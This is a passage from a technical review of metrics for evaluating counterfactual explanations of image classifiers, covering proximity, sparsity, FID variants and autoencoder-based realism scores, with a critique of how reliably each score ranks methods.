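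$$\text{FVA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\cos\left(v(x_i), v(x'_i)\right) > 0.5\right], \qquad \text{FS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\left(v(x_i), v(x'_i)\right)$$

Face verification accuracy (FVA) is the share of pairs that the network classifies as the same person. Most recent methods score so high on it that it no longer distinguishes them. In a comparison by Luu and colleagues on a smile classifier, two versions of ACE and their own method all scored 100 per cent. Face similarity (FS) averages the similarities without a cut-off, and the same three methods scored 0.84, 0.89 and 0.90 on it.

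Both scores can mislead because the explained model may depend on something that also affects identity. TIME had a face similarity of 0.79 when it explained a smile classifier but 0.63 when it explained an age classifier. Part of the drop may come from stronger editing, but making someone look decades older inevitably changes the face, so a low score doesn't prove that the method changed too much. Irrelevant changes to hairstyle, lighting or background may also barely lower the score, because face-recognition networks are trained to recognise people despite them.

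Face similarity also depends on how strongly a method edits the image to flip the prediction. Jeanneret and colleagues tested TIME on 1,000 faces, varying two settings that control the strength of the edit. At the weakest combination, 30 per cent of predictions flipped and face similarity was 0.90. At the strongest, 95 per cent flipped and similarity fell to 0.63. Two methods with very different flip rates are therefore hard to compare on proximity, because the gap between them may only reflect how each was tuned.

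### Counting attributes

A person is more likely to describe a change as "she now has a beard" than as a number of pixels. The mean number of attributes changed (MNAC) follows this way of describing images. For each attribute $a$ in a set $A$, such as the 40 facial attributes in the CelebA dataset, a separate classifier $O_a$ decides whether the attribute is present. MNAC is the average number of decisions that differ between original and counterfactual:

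$$\text{MNAC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{a \in A} \mathbb{1}\left[O_a(x'_i) \neq O_a(x_i)\right]$$

Papers treat a lower MNAC as better, even though an unaltered copy would get the lowest possible score, zero. Luu and colleagues report 0.84 for their method on an age classifier, the best result in their comparison. A mean of 0.84 implies that no attribute changed for at least 16 per cent of the images. CelebA's attributes include "young", so a visible change of age should have changed at least one. In those cases the change may have been too weak for the attribute classifiers to detect, or the flip may have been adversarial. Evaluators should report separately how often the target attribute changed and how many others changed with it.

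MNAC also depends on a cut-off, so an attribute counts as changed when its probability goes from 0.49 to 0.51, but not when it goes from 0.51 to 0.99. MNAC covers only labelled attributes, so a method could alter the background without affecting the score.

Another objection concerns attributes that naturally occur together. A real smile tends to raise the cheeks, so a realistic change from "serious" to "smiling" may also change "high cheekbones", and MNAC counts two changes. Jeanneret and colleagues had proposed the correlation difference (CD) in earlier work for this reason. It compares how strongly the target attribute $q$ goes together with each other attribute in the originals, $c_{q,a}$, and in the counterfactuals, $c'_{q,a}$:

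$$\text{CD}_q = \sum_{a \in A} \left| c'_{q,a} - c_{q,a} \right|$$

Luu and colleagues write the formula as an average over images, but a correlation is a property of a set of images, so evaluators cannot use the score to judge a single explanation. A lower value means that the counterfactuals preserve the correlations in the data, which is a doubtful aim when the evaluator is looking for shortcuts. Suppose most blond people in the data are women. A method that turns women into men whenever it darkens their hair would reproduce the correlation and score well. A method that only darkens the hair would score worse, even though its counterfactuals show much more clearly what the model responds to.

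MNAC measures how much changed and CD measures whether the changes follow the usual patterns, so neither can replace the other. Jeanneret and colleagues present CD as an improvement on MNAC, whereas Luu and colleagues say that MNAC overcomes the limitations of CD. A method can do well on one and badly on the other. On the smile classifier, Luu and colleagues' method had the lowest MNAC in their comparison and the worst CD. They attribute the poor CD to a mismatch between the network used to compute it and the one they were explaining.

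The Label Variation Score (LVS), which Hvilshøj and colleagues introduced, avoids both the cut-off and the single total. For each label $l$, a separate classifier $o_l$ gives a probability for each possible value, and the score is the average difference between its outputs for the original and the counterfactual:

$$\text{LVS}_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_{JS}\left[\,o_l(x_i) \,\Vert\, o_l(x'_i)\,\right]$$

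The Jensen–Shannon divergence $d_{JS}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is 0 if they are identical and, measured in bits, 1 if they do not overlap. If the probability of "makeup" drops from 0.95 to 0.05, the divergence is 0.71, while a drop in "smiling" from 0.60 to 0.55 in the same image gives only 0.002. The evaluator gets one score per label and can judge whether each change makes sense. For example, when a method removes makeup, lipstick should probably disappear too, but the smile should stay.

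Hvilshøj and colleagues tested LVS on images of handwritten digits in which a few coloured pixels in the top left corner determine the label and the digit is irrelevant. Their generative method had a high score for the corner label and zero for the digit, as it should. The two methods that search by gradient had lower scores for the corner and also changed the digit. LVS requires several labels for each image and a classifier for each label, and it can't detect changes in anything unlabelled. The evaluator also has to decide which changes are acceptable, which makes it harder to rank methods but may make it easier to find out what went wrong.

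### How concentrated the change is

Bender, Kunz and colleagues measure how far the change is concentrated in a few attributes. They use a network that describes each image by $d$ meaningful quantities, such as how blond and how male a face looks. If $\Delta$ is the list of differences between original and counterfactual, the Hoyer sparsity is

$$\text{Sparsity} = \frac{\sqrt{d} - \lVert\Delta\rVert_1 / \lVert\Delta\rVert_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1}$$

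The score is 1 if only one quantity changed and 0 if all of them changed equally. Bender and colleagues had used a simpler formula in 2025. They divided the average change, leaving out the largest, by the largest change, and subtracted the result from 1. The two formulas agree on the extremes but can differ widely in between:

| Change across 40 attributes | 2025 formula | Hoyer sparsity |
|---|---|---|
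| One changes by 1, the rest stay the same | 1 | 1 |
| One changes by 1, the rest by 0.1 each | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| All change equally | 0 | 0 |
| One changes by 0.01, the rest stay the same | 1 | 1 |

Hoyer sparsity penalises an accumulation of faint changes much more. The score also depends on the number of attributes compared, which was 40 in the 2025 paper and two in the 2026 paper. The method from the 2025 paper scored 79 per cent for sparsity on a blond-hair classifier in that paper, and 30 per cent on a different blond-hair classifier in the 2026 paper. Even if the classifiers had been the same, the two percentages would not be comparable, because the papers used different formulas and attributes.

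The main weakness of both formulas, shown in the last row of the table, is that they depend only on the proportions of the changes, so a change too faint to notice can get a perfect score. Both papers make this worse by averaging sparsity over successful flips only. In the 2025 paper, ACE scored 99.5 per cent for sparsity on the dataset of small squares, although it flipped very few predictions. The choice of quantities can also favour one method. Bender, Kunz and colleagues acknowledge that, for faces, the network used for their score was trained on the same annotations that define the directions in which their method edits.

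### How soon the prediction turns

Counterfactual Transition (COUT) is meant to show whether a small part of the edit is enough to change the prediction. As Luu and colleagues describe it, the evaluator ranks the pixels by how much they changed and copies them from the counterfactual into the original in $T$ groups, starting with the most altered. After each group, the explained model gives its probabilities for the original class $y$ and the target class $y'$. Averaging each probability over the whole transition gives an area under the curve, and COUT is the difference between the two areas:

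$$\text{COUT} = \text{AUPC}(y') - \text{AUPC}(y), \qquad \text{AUPC}(c) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{f_c(x_t) + f_c(x_{t+1})}{2}$$

Here $x_0$ is the original, $x_T$ is the counterfactual, and $f_c$ is the explained model's probability for class $c$. The score lies between −1 and 1, and higher is better. Suppose there are two classes and the pixels are changed in four groups. If the target probability rises from 0.1 to 0.7 after the first group and is 0.9 after each later group, COUT is 0.5. If it stays at 0.1 until the last group and then rises to 0.9, COUT is −0.6. The final prediction is the same in both cases, but in the second it changes only after the whole edit has been made.

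COUT relies entirely on the explained model, so an adversarial dot that flips the prediction when the first group of pixels is swapped in could score close to 1. The intermediate images also combine parts of two pictures, unlike anything in the training data, so the model's response to them may be unreliable. Invalid counterfactuals, which never reach the target class, also lower the average score. When Luu and colleagues restricted their edits to a smaller region, COUT rose from 0.79 to 0.84 on 100 images, while validity fell from 100 to 95 per cent.

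There is also some confusion about how COUT is computed. Jeanneret and colleagues describe it as the probability of the target class over a series of blends between the two images. Blending changes all the pixels at once, so it would show how strong the edit has to be, but not how much of the image it has to cover. A paper that reports COUT should state which procedure it used.

### The same measure under different names

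The headings in a results table are a poor guide to what the numbers measure, because papers use the same metric for different properties. *Looking in the mirror* uses LPIPS to measure sparsity, which it defines as little change in an abstract feature space. Bender, Kunz and colleagues group LPIPS with realism and proximity scores. According to Bender and colleagues, the DiME paper used it to measure diversity, by comparing several counterfactuals of the same original.

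Luu and colleagues list $L_1$ and $L_2$ under sparsity, although edit A has low values on both while changing every pixel value in the image. Jeanneret and colleagues put proximity and sparsity under one heading. Anyone comparing papers has to check that they use the same formulas, networks and scales.

### Is the smallest change the best one?

All of these measures except CD and LVS are based on the assumption that less change is better. Jeanneret et al. and Luu et al. defend this assumption with the familiar argument that unnecessary changes hide or misrepresent what the model relies on.

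A small change shows where the decision boundary is. A refused loan applicant learns more from hearing that an income of £45,000 would have been enough than that £200,000 would have been. A larger change is also harder for someone who has to make it herself.

Bender and colleagues accept that a large distance mixes relevant and irrelevant changes. But they reject the idea that the smallest change is therefore the clearest, as in their example of the borderline smile. They think a person learns more from one clear change to one feature than from many faint changes, so they consider changing few features more important than keeping the distance short.

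Bender, Kunz and colleagues report no proximity scores because they think proximity "rewards the wrong thing". Their method describes an image by a set of components, such as hair colour, and changes one component at a time. It could calculate the exact step that reaches the decision boundary, but it moves the component further, to the highest or lowest value found in a set of real images. Changes can still be too large. When they tried fixed step sizes on faces, small steps barely changed the picture and large ones produced images that no longer looked like real faces.

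The experiments in *Looking in the mirror* support part of this argument. The researchers first trained their generator with a penalty on the distance from the original image. It learned to produce adversarial examples, which looked like the original but which the classifier assigned to the target class. The researchers then replaced the penalty with one that keeps distances between images proportional to distances in the classifier's feature space.

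Their final method can also produce a series of images that starts at the original, crosses the decision boundary and continues past it. For blood cells and most of the clothing examples they show, the first image to flip the prediction still looked adversarial, while images further along showed recognisable features of the target class. Yet the first image to flip the prediction had better distance scores. For clothing, its average $L_1$ distance was 0.12, compared with 0.25 at the end of the series.

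Pixel distance can also favour an unfaithful explanation. For the network that classifies small squares by their background, a faithful counterfactual has to change nearly every pixel. Changing each pixel of the square by the same amount instead would give a much lower $L_0$, $L_1$ and $L_2$, but it would alter a feature that the model hardly uses. The faithful edit is sparse only if the background counts as one feature.

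Counting changed features has drawbacks too. Bender, Kunz and colleagues found that when a classifier relies about equally on two features, changing only one leaves the other pointing to the original class, and whether the prediction flips becomes "a coin toss". Changing both flips it more reliably but is less sparse. Counting also requires a list of features and misses any change outside that list.

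Dropping proximity scores altogether removes a useful check. Bender, Kunz and colleagues report that edits meant to add tracks to photographs of railway cars often rearranged the whole scene. A distance measured outside the intended region would have detected this, as would $S^3$ if the change was large enough.

Much of the disagreement disappears if evaluators separate how many features changed from how far each one moved. Both sides want few features to change, but they differ on how far the relevant one should move. That depends on the purpose. An applicant who wants a loan needs the nearest change that would work, while a developer looking for a shortcut the model has learned needs a change that is easy to see. Distance is still useful for comparing methods that have passed other checks, and Hvilshøj and colleagues suggest using it when two methods do equally well on realism and LVS.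 The claim that people learn more from one clear change needs to be tested on people, and Bender, Kunz and colleagues list a blinded human study among their future work.

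## Measuring realism

Realism is how much a counterfactual looks like a genuine example from the data, so realism scores compare counterfactuals with a sample of genuine images. A counterfactual can look unlike any real photo even if it stays close to its original and changes only one feature.

### The Fréchet Inception Distance

The standard score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced it to judge generative adversarial networks, and researchers working on counterfactuals adopted it. An evaluator computes it in three steps:

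1. Run all the genuine images and all the counterfactuals through Inception V3, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Record each image's activations in a late layer, usually 2,048 numbers.
2. For each of the two sets, compute the mean of every feature and the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together.
3. Compare the two means and the two matrices.

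The comparison uses this formula:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_c \rVert_2^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_c - 2\left(\Sigma_r \Sigma_c\right)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ are the mean and covariance matrix of the genuine images, $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma_c$ are those of the counterfactuals, and the trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better. With a single feature the formula reduces to

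$$\text{FID} = (\mu_r - \mu_c)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_c)^2$$

Suppose the feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the genuine images, and a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2 in the counterfactuals. The FID is then 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29.

Heusel and colleagues tested FID on deliberately damaged images. They added noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and mixed ImageNet pictures into a set of faces. FID rose steadily with the amount of damage in each case, so it detects faults that affect a whole set of images.

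When the features follow a normal distribution, the FID formula equals the squared Wasserstein distance, a standard distance between distributions. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) points out that Inception features are not normally distributed. The score can still be computed for them, but it depends only on their means and covariances. For example, if a single feature equals −1 in half the images of one set and 1 in the other half, and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in a second set, the FID between the two sets is zero even though the distributions are very different.

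### What FID cannot detect

FID measures the realism of a set of images, not of each explanation. Suppose 999 of 1,000 counterfactuals perfectly match the genuine images on a feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the last one has a value of 10, far outside the data. The FID is about 0.002, so someone shown that last image could not tell from the score that it is unrealistic.

The formula also doesn't depend on which counterfactual belongs to which original. If an evaluator shuffled the counterfactuals, so that each original was paired with one made for a different face, the means and covariances would stay the same. Hvilshøj and colleagues note that a good generator could therefore score well with realistic pictures unrelated to the inputs.

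Most papers compute FID between the counterfactuals and the original images, so a method that returned every original unchanged would get a perfect score of zero. A low FID can therefore mean either that the counterfactuals look real or that they hardly differ from the originals, so it makes some sense that Rodríguez and colleagues used it to measure proximity.

Computing FID against the original images causes another problem, because counterfactuals are supposed to change class. Suppose 20 per cent of a set of portraits show blond people, and a perfect method flips the hair colour in every portrait, so that 80 per cent do. On a feature that equals 1 for blond hair and 0 otherwise, the mean moves from 0.2 to 0.8 while the standard deviation stays at 0.4, so the FID is 0.36 even though every picture is flawless. Väth and colleagues interpret FID as agreement with the target class, but they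 define it as a comparison with the originals, so excellent leopards made from cheetahs could score worse than cheetahs with a few faint changes. Comparing the counterfactuals with real images of leopards would measure agreement with the target class.

### Comparing with other images

*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, the paper that introduced ACE, argues that most pixels in a counterfactual are unchanged from the original image and dominate the FID score. It proposes split FID (sFID) instead. The evaluator divides the dataset in two, generates counterfactuals for one half, and computes their FID against the original images in the other half, so no counterfactual is compared with its own original. The paper repeats this ten times and takes the mean.

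Later papers describe slightly different procedures under the same name. In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), each half serves once as the source of counterfactuals and once as the reference, and the score is the mean of the two results. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) describes dividing the sets into folds and averaging over them. The number and size of the folds affect the result, so a paper should state both.

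Results in the ACE paper show how much the correction matters. On photographs taken from cars, DiME had an FID of 13.70 and one version of ACE had 2.09. Their sFID scores were much closer, at 26.06 and 22.13. ACE restores most of the original pixels in its last step, so those pixels probably account for a large part of its lead on FID. In a test on faces with an age classifier, the correction reversed the ranking. The other version of ACE had a better FID than DiME (16.4 against 18.7) but a slightly worse sFID (28.2 against 27.8).

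The paper also scored ACE's intermediate images, which come straight from the attack and contain visible artefacts. For the age classifier, these had a better FID but a worse sFID than images cleaned up with the diffusion model. This would be expected if ordinary FID improves when images stay close to their originals, even if they contain artefacts.

Split FID (sFID) still does not penalise a method for doing nothing. Unaltered originals are real photographs, so they resemble the other half of the dataset about as closely as any images can. Their sFID is above zero only because two random halves of a dataset differ slightly. Evaluators should report this value as a baseline, since a method that scores 22 is close to real photographs if they score 20, but far from them if they score 5. A second useful baseline is the score of images that the generator reconstructs without editing them. If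 these score as badly as the counterfactuals, the poor score comes from the generator rather than the edits.

### How many images, and which network

FID computed from a limited sample is usually too high. Two samples from the same source never have exactly the same mean, and the formula squares the difference, so chance errors add up across features instead of canceling. The covariances have the same problem on a larger scale, because 2,048 features give more than two million distinct entries to estimate.

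In *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that, for $n$ images and $d$ normally distributed features, the systematic error of the usual calculation of this distance can be as large as a constant times $d^2/n$. To keep the error below a fixed size, an evaluator may therefore need a number of images proportional to $d^2$, and $d^2$ is about four million for 2,048 features. The random variation is much smaller, so repeating the calculation on new samples can give nearly the same wrong answer every time and make it look reliable.

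Using the same number of images for every method does not remove this error. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that the error also depends on the generator, so one model can score better than another just because its error is smaller. *Demystifying MMD GANs* gives cases in which the usual calculation tends to rank two models in the wrong order. Chen and colleagues report that in one of these cases, with 2,048 features, the ranking was still consistently wrong at 50,000 images. *Demystifying MMD GANs* also proves that no way of calculating FID from samples avoids systematic error in every case.

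Chong and Forsyth reduce this error by computing FID at several sample sizes and extrapolating to an infinite sample. In the simplest version, which Chen and colleagues describe, the evaluator splits the images into one-third and two-thirds, doubles the FID of the larger part and subtracts the FID of the smaller. Suppose the true FID is 10 and the error is 60,000 divided by the number of images. With 30,000 images, the smaller part has an FID of 16 and the larger part 13, and 2 × 13 − 16 gives 10. Real errors follow this rule only approximately, so Chen and colleagues add further correction terms. In their tests on ImageNet generators, one of their methods needed 10,000 images to match the accuracy of the older extrapolation with 50,000.

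Few evaluations of counterfactuals use even 10,000 images, because each counterfactual can take hundreds of steps through a generator. Extrapolation may not help much with so few images. According to Chen and colleagues, its remaining error is on the order of $d^3/n^2$, which is smaller than $d^2/n$ only when the number of images $n$ exceeds the number of features $d$. Their analysis also assumes that the evaluator knows the exact mean and covariance of the genuine images, whereas split FID estimates them from half a dataset.

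Väth and colleagues computed FID on groups of 50 images, using a version with 64 features instead of the usual 2,048. Using 64 features is far better for groups this small, but there are still fewer images than features, so the covariance matrix cannot describe variation in every direction. The scores are also on a different scale and are not comparable with scores from the usual version.

Validity affects the sample size too. The ACE paper notes that researchers usually compute FID on valid counterfactuals only. A method that fails on many originals therefore has fewer images, which tends to raise its FID. As with distances, the fairest comparison uses only the originals for which every method succeeded.

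The embedding network determines which differences between images affect the realism score. Inception V3 was trained to distinguish everyday objects, so its features may barely reflect a detail that matters in a radiograph. It also takes images of 299 by 299 pixels. Hvilshøj and colleagues worked with images of 64 by 64 pixels, so they used the last hidden layer of a small network identical to the one they were explaining. However, an adversarial change pushes the explained model's late features towards those of the target class, so if the embedding comes from that same model, an adversarial example may look like a genuine member of the target class.

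Two programs can give different FID scores for the same images, even when they use the same network. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) reports work by Parmar and colleagues, who found that common software libraries resize images differently, sometimes introducing artefacts, and that such details can change FID drastically. They published a standard implementation, Clean-FID. Anyone comparing methods should recompute all the scores with one program instead of copying them from earlier papers.

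### Scores for a single image: IM1 and IM2

*Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019) proposes two scores for individual counterfactuals, both based on autoencoders. An autoencoder trained only on handwritten 3s should reconstruct another 3 well and a 5 badly, so its reconstruction error indicates how typical an image is of that class.

A separate realism score for each class is useful because an input can be plausible in general but implausible for its new class. For example, a model may value a house below £500,000, and adding bedrooms without adding floor space may raise the valuation above that figure. The changed house resembles houses in the data overall, but not houses worth more than £500,000.

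Let $AE_q$ be an autoencoder trained on the target class, $AE_p$ one trained on the original class and $AE$ one trained on all classes. For a counterfactual $x'$,

$$\text{IM1} = \frac{\lVert x' - AE_q(x') \rVert_2^2}{\lVert x' - AE_p(x') \rVert_2^2 + \varepsilon}, \qquad \text{IM2} = \frac{\lVert AE_q(x') - AE(x') \rVert_2^2}{\lVert x' \rVert_1 + \varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero, and lower values of both metrics are better. IM1 is below 1 when the target-class autoencoder reconstructs the counterfactual better than the original-class one does. Van Looveren and Klaise show a 5 that a network classifies as a 3 after a few sparse changes, though it still looks like a 5. Its IM1 is 1.81, while a 5 that they turned into a readable 6 has an IM1 of 1.04. The more realistic counterfactual has the lower score, but even that score is slightly above 1, so 1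 is not a reliable boundary between good and bad counterfactuals.

IM1 is a ratio, so it doesn't show how large the errors are. Errors of 2 and 4 give the same score as errors of 20 and 40, though an image with the larger errors may resemble neither class. Hvilshøj and colleagues cite Mahajan and colleagues' recommendation to report the numerator and denominator separately. They also point out that some classes are easier to reconstruct than others. A digit 1 is a single stroke, so a counterfactual 1 may score better than an equally good 8.

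Tiny changes can also get good scores. An autoencoder trained on one class may have learned to copy images in general, particularly complex ones. Both autoencoders then reconstruct an adversarial example about equally well, so IM1 is near 1, as it was for the readable 6.

IM2 has a more basic fault, which is that its numerator compares two reconstructions with each other and never with the counterfactual. If a counterfactual is covered in meaningless specks, both autoencoders may leave them out and return the same clean digit, which gives a numerator near zero. Bright specks also increase the denominator, which improves the score further. Hvilshøj and colleagues report that Schut and colleagues showed that IM2 fails to identify images from outside the data.

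Neither score is easy to compare between papers. Hvilshøj and colleagues knew of no publicly available autoencoders for computing them, so research groups train their own. Even the scaling of the pixel values changes the results.

### Density and distance in tabular data

For tabular data with a few dozen features, an evaluator can directly estimate how common a combination of values is. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 14 methods on 18 datasets, fits a density model to each class and reports the log-likelihood of each counterfactual. Higher values mean that the counterfactual lies where data are dense. The benchmark groups the training data by the explained model's predictions, not by the true labels, so a counterfactual is plausible if it resembles the examples the model already assigns to the target class.

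A simpler approach measures the distance from the counterfactual to its nearest neighbour among genuine members of the target class. A large distance marks an outlier. The nearest neighbour may itself be an outlier, however, so Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, average over a sample $X_{y'}$ of the target class:

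$$\text{implausibility}(x') = \frac{1}{|X_{y'}|}\sum_{x \in X_{y'}} d(x', x)$$

The average distance also has a weakness when a class consists of separate groups. Suppose half of the members have the value 0 and half the value 10. A counterfactual at 5, where there are no data, has an average distance of 5, and so does one at 0, which matches half the class exactly. Their nearest-neighbour distances are 5 and 0, so it makes sense to compute both measures.

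### Does a counterfactual have to look real?

All these scores are based on the assumption that a more realistic counterfactual is a better explanation. The ACE paper gives one good argument for this. If a method inserts an object that looks unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction flips, a viewer cannot tell whether the model responded to the object or to the strangeness of the image.

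In *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, Schut, Key and colleagues (2021) argue that counterfactuals differ from adversarial examples in being realistic and unambiguous. An image halfway between a 9 and a 4 may be realistic, since people do write such digits, but it is ambiguous, so a viewer learns little from it. To meet both conditions without a generator, Schut and colleagues train several networks on the same data and change the image until the networks' average confidence in the target class is high. Separately trained networks tend to disagree about unfamiliar inputs, so agreement suggests that the image resembles the training data.

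A realistic image can still obscure which features the model uses. The clearest way to show that the face classifier relies on beards is to show the same fair-haired woman with a beard. A generator that has rarely seen such a face may turn her into a man instead. The result looks natural but suggests that the model responds to gender. A crudely pasted beard would look absurd, but it would point to the right feature if the model responds to it as it does to real beards.

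Better generators would not remove this conflict. An image that exposes a shortcut has to show one feature without another that usually accompanies it, so such images are rare. Scores that reward resemblance to typical members of the target class, such as IM1 and the density scores, will tend to penalise them.

Powerful generators can also weaken the link between a counterfactual and the model it is meant to explain. TIME, by Jeanneret and colleagues, adapts a large text-to-image generator to the images that the classifier puts in each class, without using the classifier's internals. If most of the faces labelled "non-blond" are male, the generator may learn to add male features whether or not the classifier responds to them. Even if the prediction flips, that does not show which change caused it. Väth and colleagues found a more extreme case with an untrained network as a control. It had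 learned nothing to explain, yet its counterfactuals had about the same FID as those for a trained network.

Bender and colleagues distinguish explanation from image editing, where a good picture is the goal. They cite Swartout and Moore's view that a misleading explanation is worse than none. A wrong explanation may also be more persuasive when the image is realistic, because nothing in the image makes the viewer suspicious.

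### Faithful first, plausible second

Altmeyer and colleagues tried to turn this priority into a measurement. They trained a simple network that read more than 90 per cent of handwritten digits correctly, then used three methods to change a 9 into a 7. Direct search produced an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9. Schut and colleagues' method, which they applied to a single network with no special provision for uncertainty, produced something like an adversarial example. REVISE, which searches with the help of a generative model, produced a much more plausible 7. The network was highly confident that all three were 7s, so validity could not show which best described what it had learned.

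They call a counterfactual plausible if it could have come from the true distribution of the target class, $p(x \mid y')$. It is faithful if it could have come from the distribution that the *model* has learned for that class, $p_\theta(x \mid y')$. To sample from the second distribution, they start with a random input and repeatedly adjust it:

$$x_{j+1} = x_j - \frac{\epsilon_j^2}{2}\nabla_x E_\theta(x_j \mid y') + \epsilon_j r_j$$

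The energy $E_\theta$ is the negative of the model's logit for the target class. Each step, of size $\epsilon_j$, moves the sample slightly toward lower energy and adds random noise $r_j$. After many steps, the samples are typical of the class according to the model. Unfaithfulness is the average distance from the counterfactual to these samples, calculated with the same formula as implausibility.

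Their own method, ECCCo, searches for counterfactuals with low energy and low uncertainty and does not need a generator. They compared it with REVISE and with the direct search of Wachter and colleagues. The table shows their results on California housing data. The models explained were a group of ordinary networks and a group that had learned to generate data as well as classify it. Lower values are better.

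| Explained model | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| | Direct search | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Networks that also generate data | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| | Direct search | 1.71 | 0.99 |

For the ordinary networks, the most faithful counterfactuals were the least plausible. For the other networks, ECCCo and REVISE were about equally faithful and similarly plausible. Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals should be only as plausible as the model permits. On this view, an odd-looking counterfactual may accurately show that the model has learned the class poorly, and a generator that makes it look more realistic would hide that problem.

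The measurement is less convincing than the argument. ECCCo has a built-in advantage on unfaithfulness because it lowers the same energy that is used to generate the reference samples. The differences on handwritten digits were small, with all the methods scoring between 0.243 and 0.248 for the simple network. Computing the score also requires access to the model's gradients and a suitable distance measure.

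For an ordinary classifier, the score may also partly reflect something that has no effect on its decisions. Adding the same amount to a classifier's raw output for every class leaves its probabilities unchanged, but if that amount varies from one input to another, the energy changes and so do the samples. Two classifiers that assign the same probabilities to every possible input could therefore have different "faithful" counterfactuals. Training a network to generate data removes much of the freedom to vary this amount, but ordinary classifier training does not.

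Realism is therefore more useful for questioning a counterfactual than for ranking methods. If an image looks wrong, the evaluator should check whether the model responded to the visible feature or to the artefacts around it. The evaluator can do this by producing the same feature another way, as Ha and Bender did when they added glasses with a separate image editor. When ACE's counterfactuals suggested that frowning made an age classifier predict "old", the researchers photographed a person before and after a frown, without changing the scene, and the prediction changed from "young" to "old". They also found that the smile classifier labelled someone with high cheekbones as smiling when the person was not. A few photographs cannot show how often this happens, but they contain no artefacts from a generator.

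## How the scores behave when they are tested

An evaluator can test a score by computing it for good and bad counterfactuals and checking that the good ones score better. When Hvilshøj and colleagues did this in 2021, they found little or no earlier research on what the scores capture. They used small images and methods that predate diffusion-based ones, but several of the scores they tested are still in common use.

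### Three methods on three datasets

The comparison covers one method from each part of the spectrum between direct search and generative models. The gradient method is Wachter and colleagues' search, and the prototype method is Van Looveren and Klaise's search guided by an autoencoder. The generative method uses an invertible network, which can classify an image and also run backwards to produce one. This method shifts the network's internal code for the original image far enough to guarantee a new prediction, then turns the code back into an image.

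The table shows averages over whole test sets, leaving out counterfactuals that did not change the predicted class. Lower is better in every column except the last. FID here uses 256 features from a small network instead of the usual 2,048.

| Dataset | Method | Elastic net distance | IM1 | IM2 (×100) | FID | Oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeMNIST | Gradient | 11.6 | 1.22 | 0.49 | 252.5 | 88% |
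| | Prototype | 47.4 | 1.03 | 1.23 | 310.0 | 56% |
| | Generative | 6.8 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.1 | 100% |
| MNIST | Gradient | 16.1 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 50.2 | 73% |
| | Prototype | 42.8 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 308.4 | 38% |
| | Generative | 99.2 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 90.7 | 93% |
| CelebA-HQ | Gradient | 147 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 205.6 | 83% |
| | Prototype | 344 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 484.1 | 33% |
| | Generative | 684 | 1.03 | 0.53 | 98.4 | 90% |

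In FakeMNIST, coloured pixels in the corner determine the label and the digit is irrelevant, so a correct counterfactual changes only the corner. The generative method did this and had the best result on every score. But this is an easy test. The correct edit covers only a few pixels, so the most faithful image is also the most realistic and the closest to the original, and the scores should agree.

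On MNIST, the ordinary handwritten digits, the scores do disagree. Turning a 7 into a readable 9 takes a new stroke. The generative method usually drew one, while the other two methods left digits whose target class was hard to recognise. The generative method did best on IM1, IM2 and the oracle score, but the gradient method did best on distance and on FID, at 50.2 against 90.7. Hvilshøj and colleagues suggest that the embedding network may filter out tiny changes, or that such changes barely affect the means and covariances that FID compares. They also write that the prototype method beat the generative one on FID, but their table shows the opposite by a wide margin.

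CelebA-HQ contains photographs of faces, and the task was to add or remove makeup. This time FID was best for the generative method, whose faces looked the most realistic. IM1 and IM2 barely separated the three methods but slightly favoured the gradient method. Distance still favoured the gradient method, at 147 against 684. FID therefore gave better scores to the less readable images on one dataset and the more realistic ones on another. The paper has no firm explanation for the difference, so an evaluator cannot know in advance which kind of image FID will favour on a new dataset.

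The oracle score ranked the generative method first every time, but by only a small margin on the faces. The gradient method's changes looked like adversarial noise, yet the second classifier repeated 83 per cent of the flips they caused, compared with 90 per cent for the generative method. Hvilshøj and colleagues count this as a success for the score. However, the score relies on meaningless changes not transferring between the networks, and most of these did.

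The scores also had faults on individual images. A handwritten 1 turned into a 7 had an IM1 half as high as the same 1 turned into a 0, although the two results looked about equally realistic. An almost completely black image had a better (lower) IM2 than a readable 8, presumably because an autoencoder can easily reconstruct a nearly empty image. Darkening images generally lowered IM2, so a method could improve its score by erasing the digit. Hvilshøj and colleagues conclude that IM1 is usable as an average over many digits but not for judging a single digit, and that neither score is much use on complex images.

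The experiment cannot show which method is best, because the generative method explained a different network from the other two. It is more informative about the scores, since we can compare a score with the pictures whichever network was explained. The oracle score does depend on the explained network, but this should have helped the gradient and prototype methods, because the second classifier had the same architecture as the network they explained. They still scored lower. A more serious limitation is that the researchers decided which pictures were good by looking at examples themselves.

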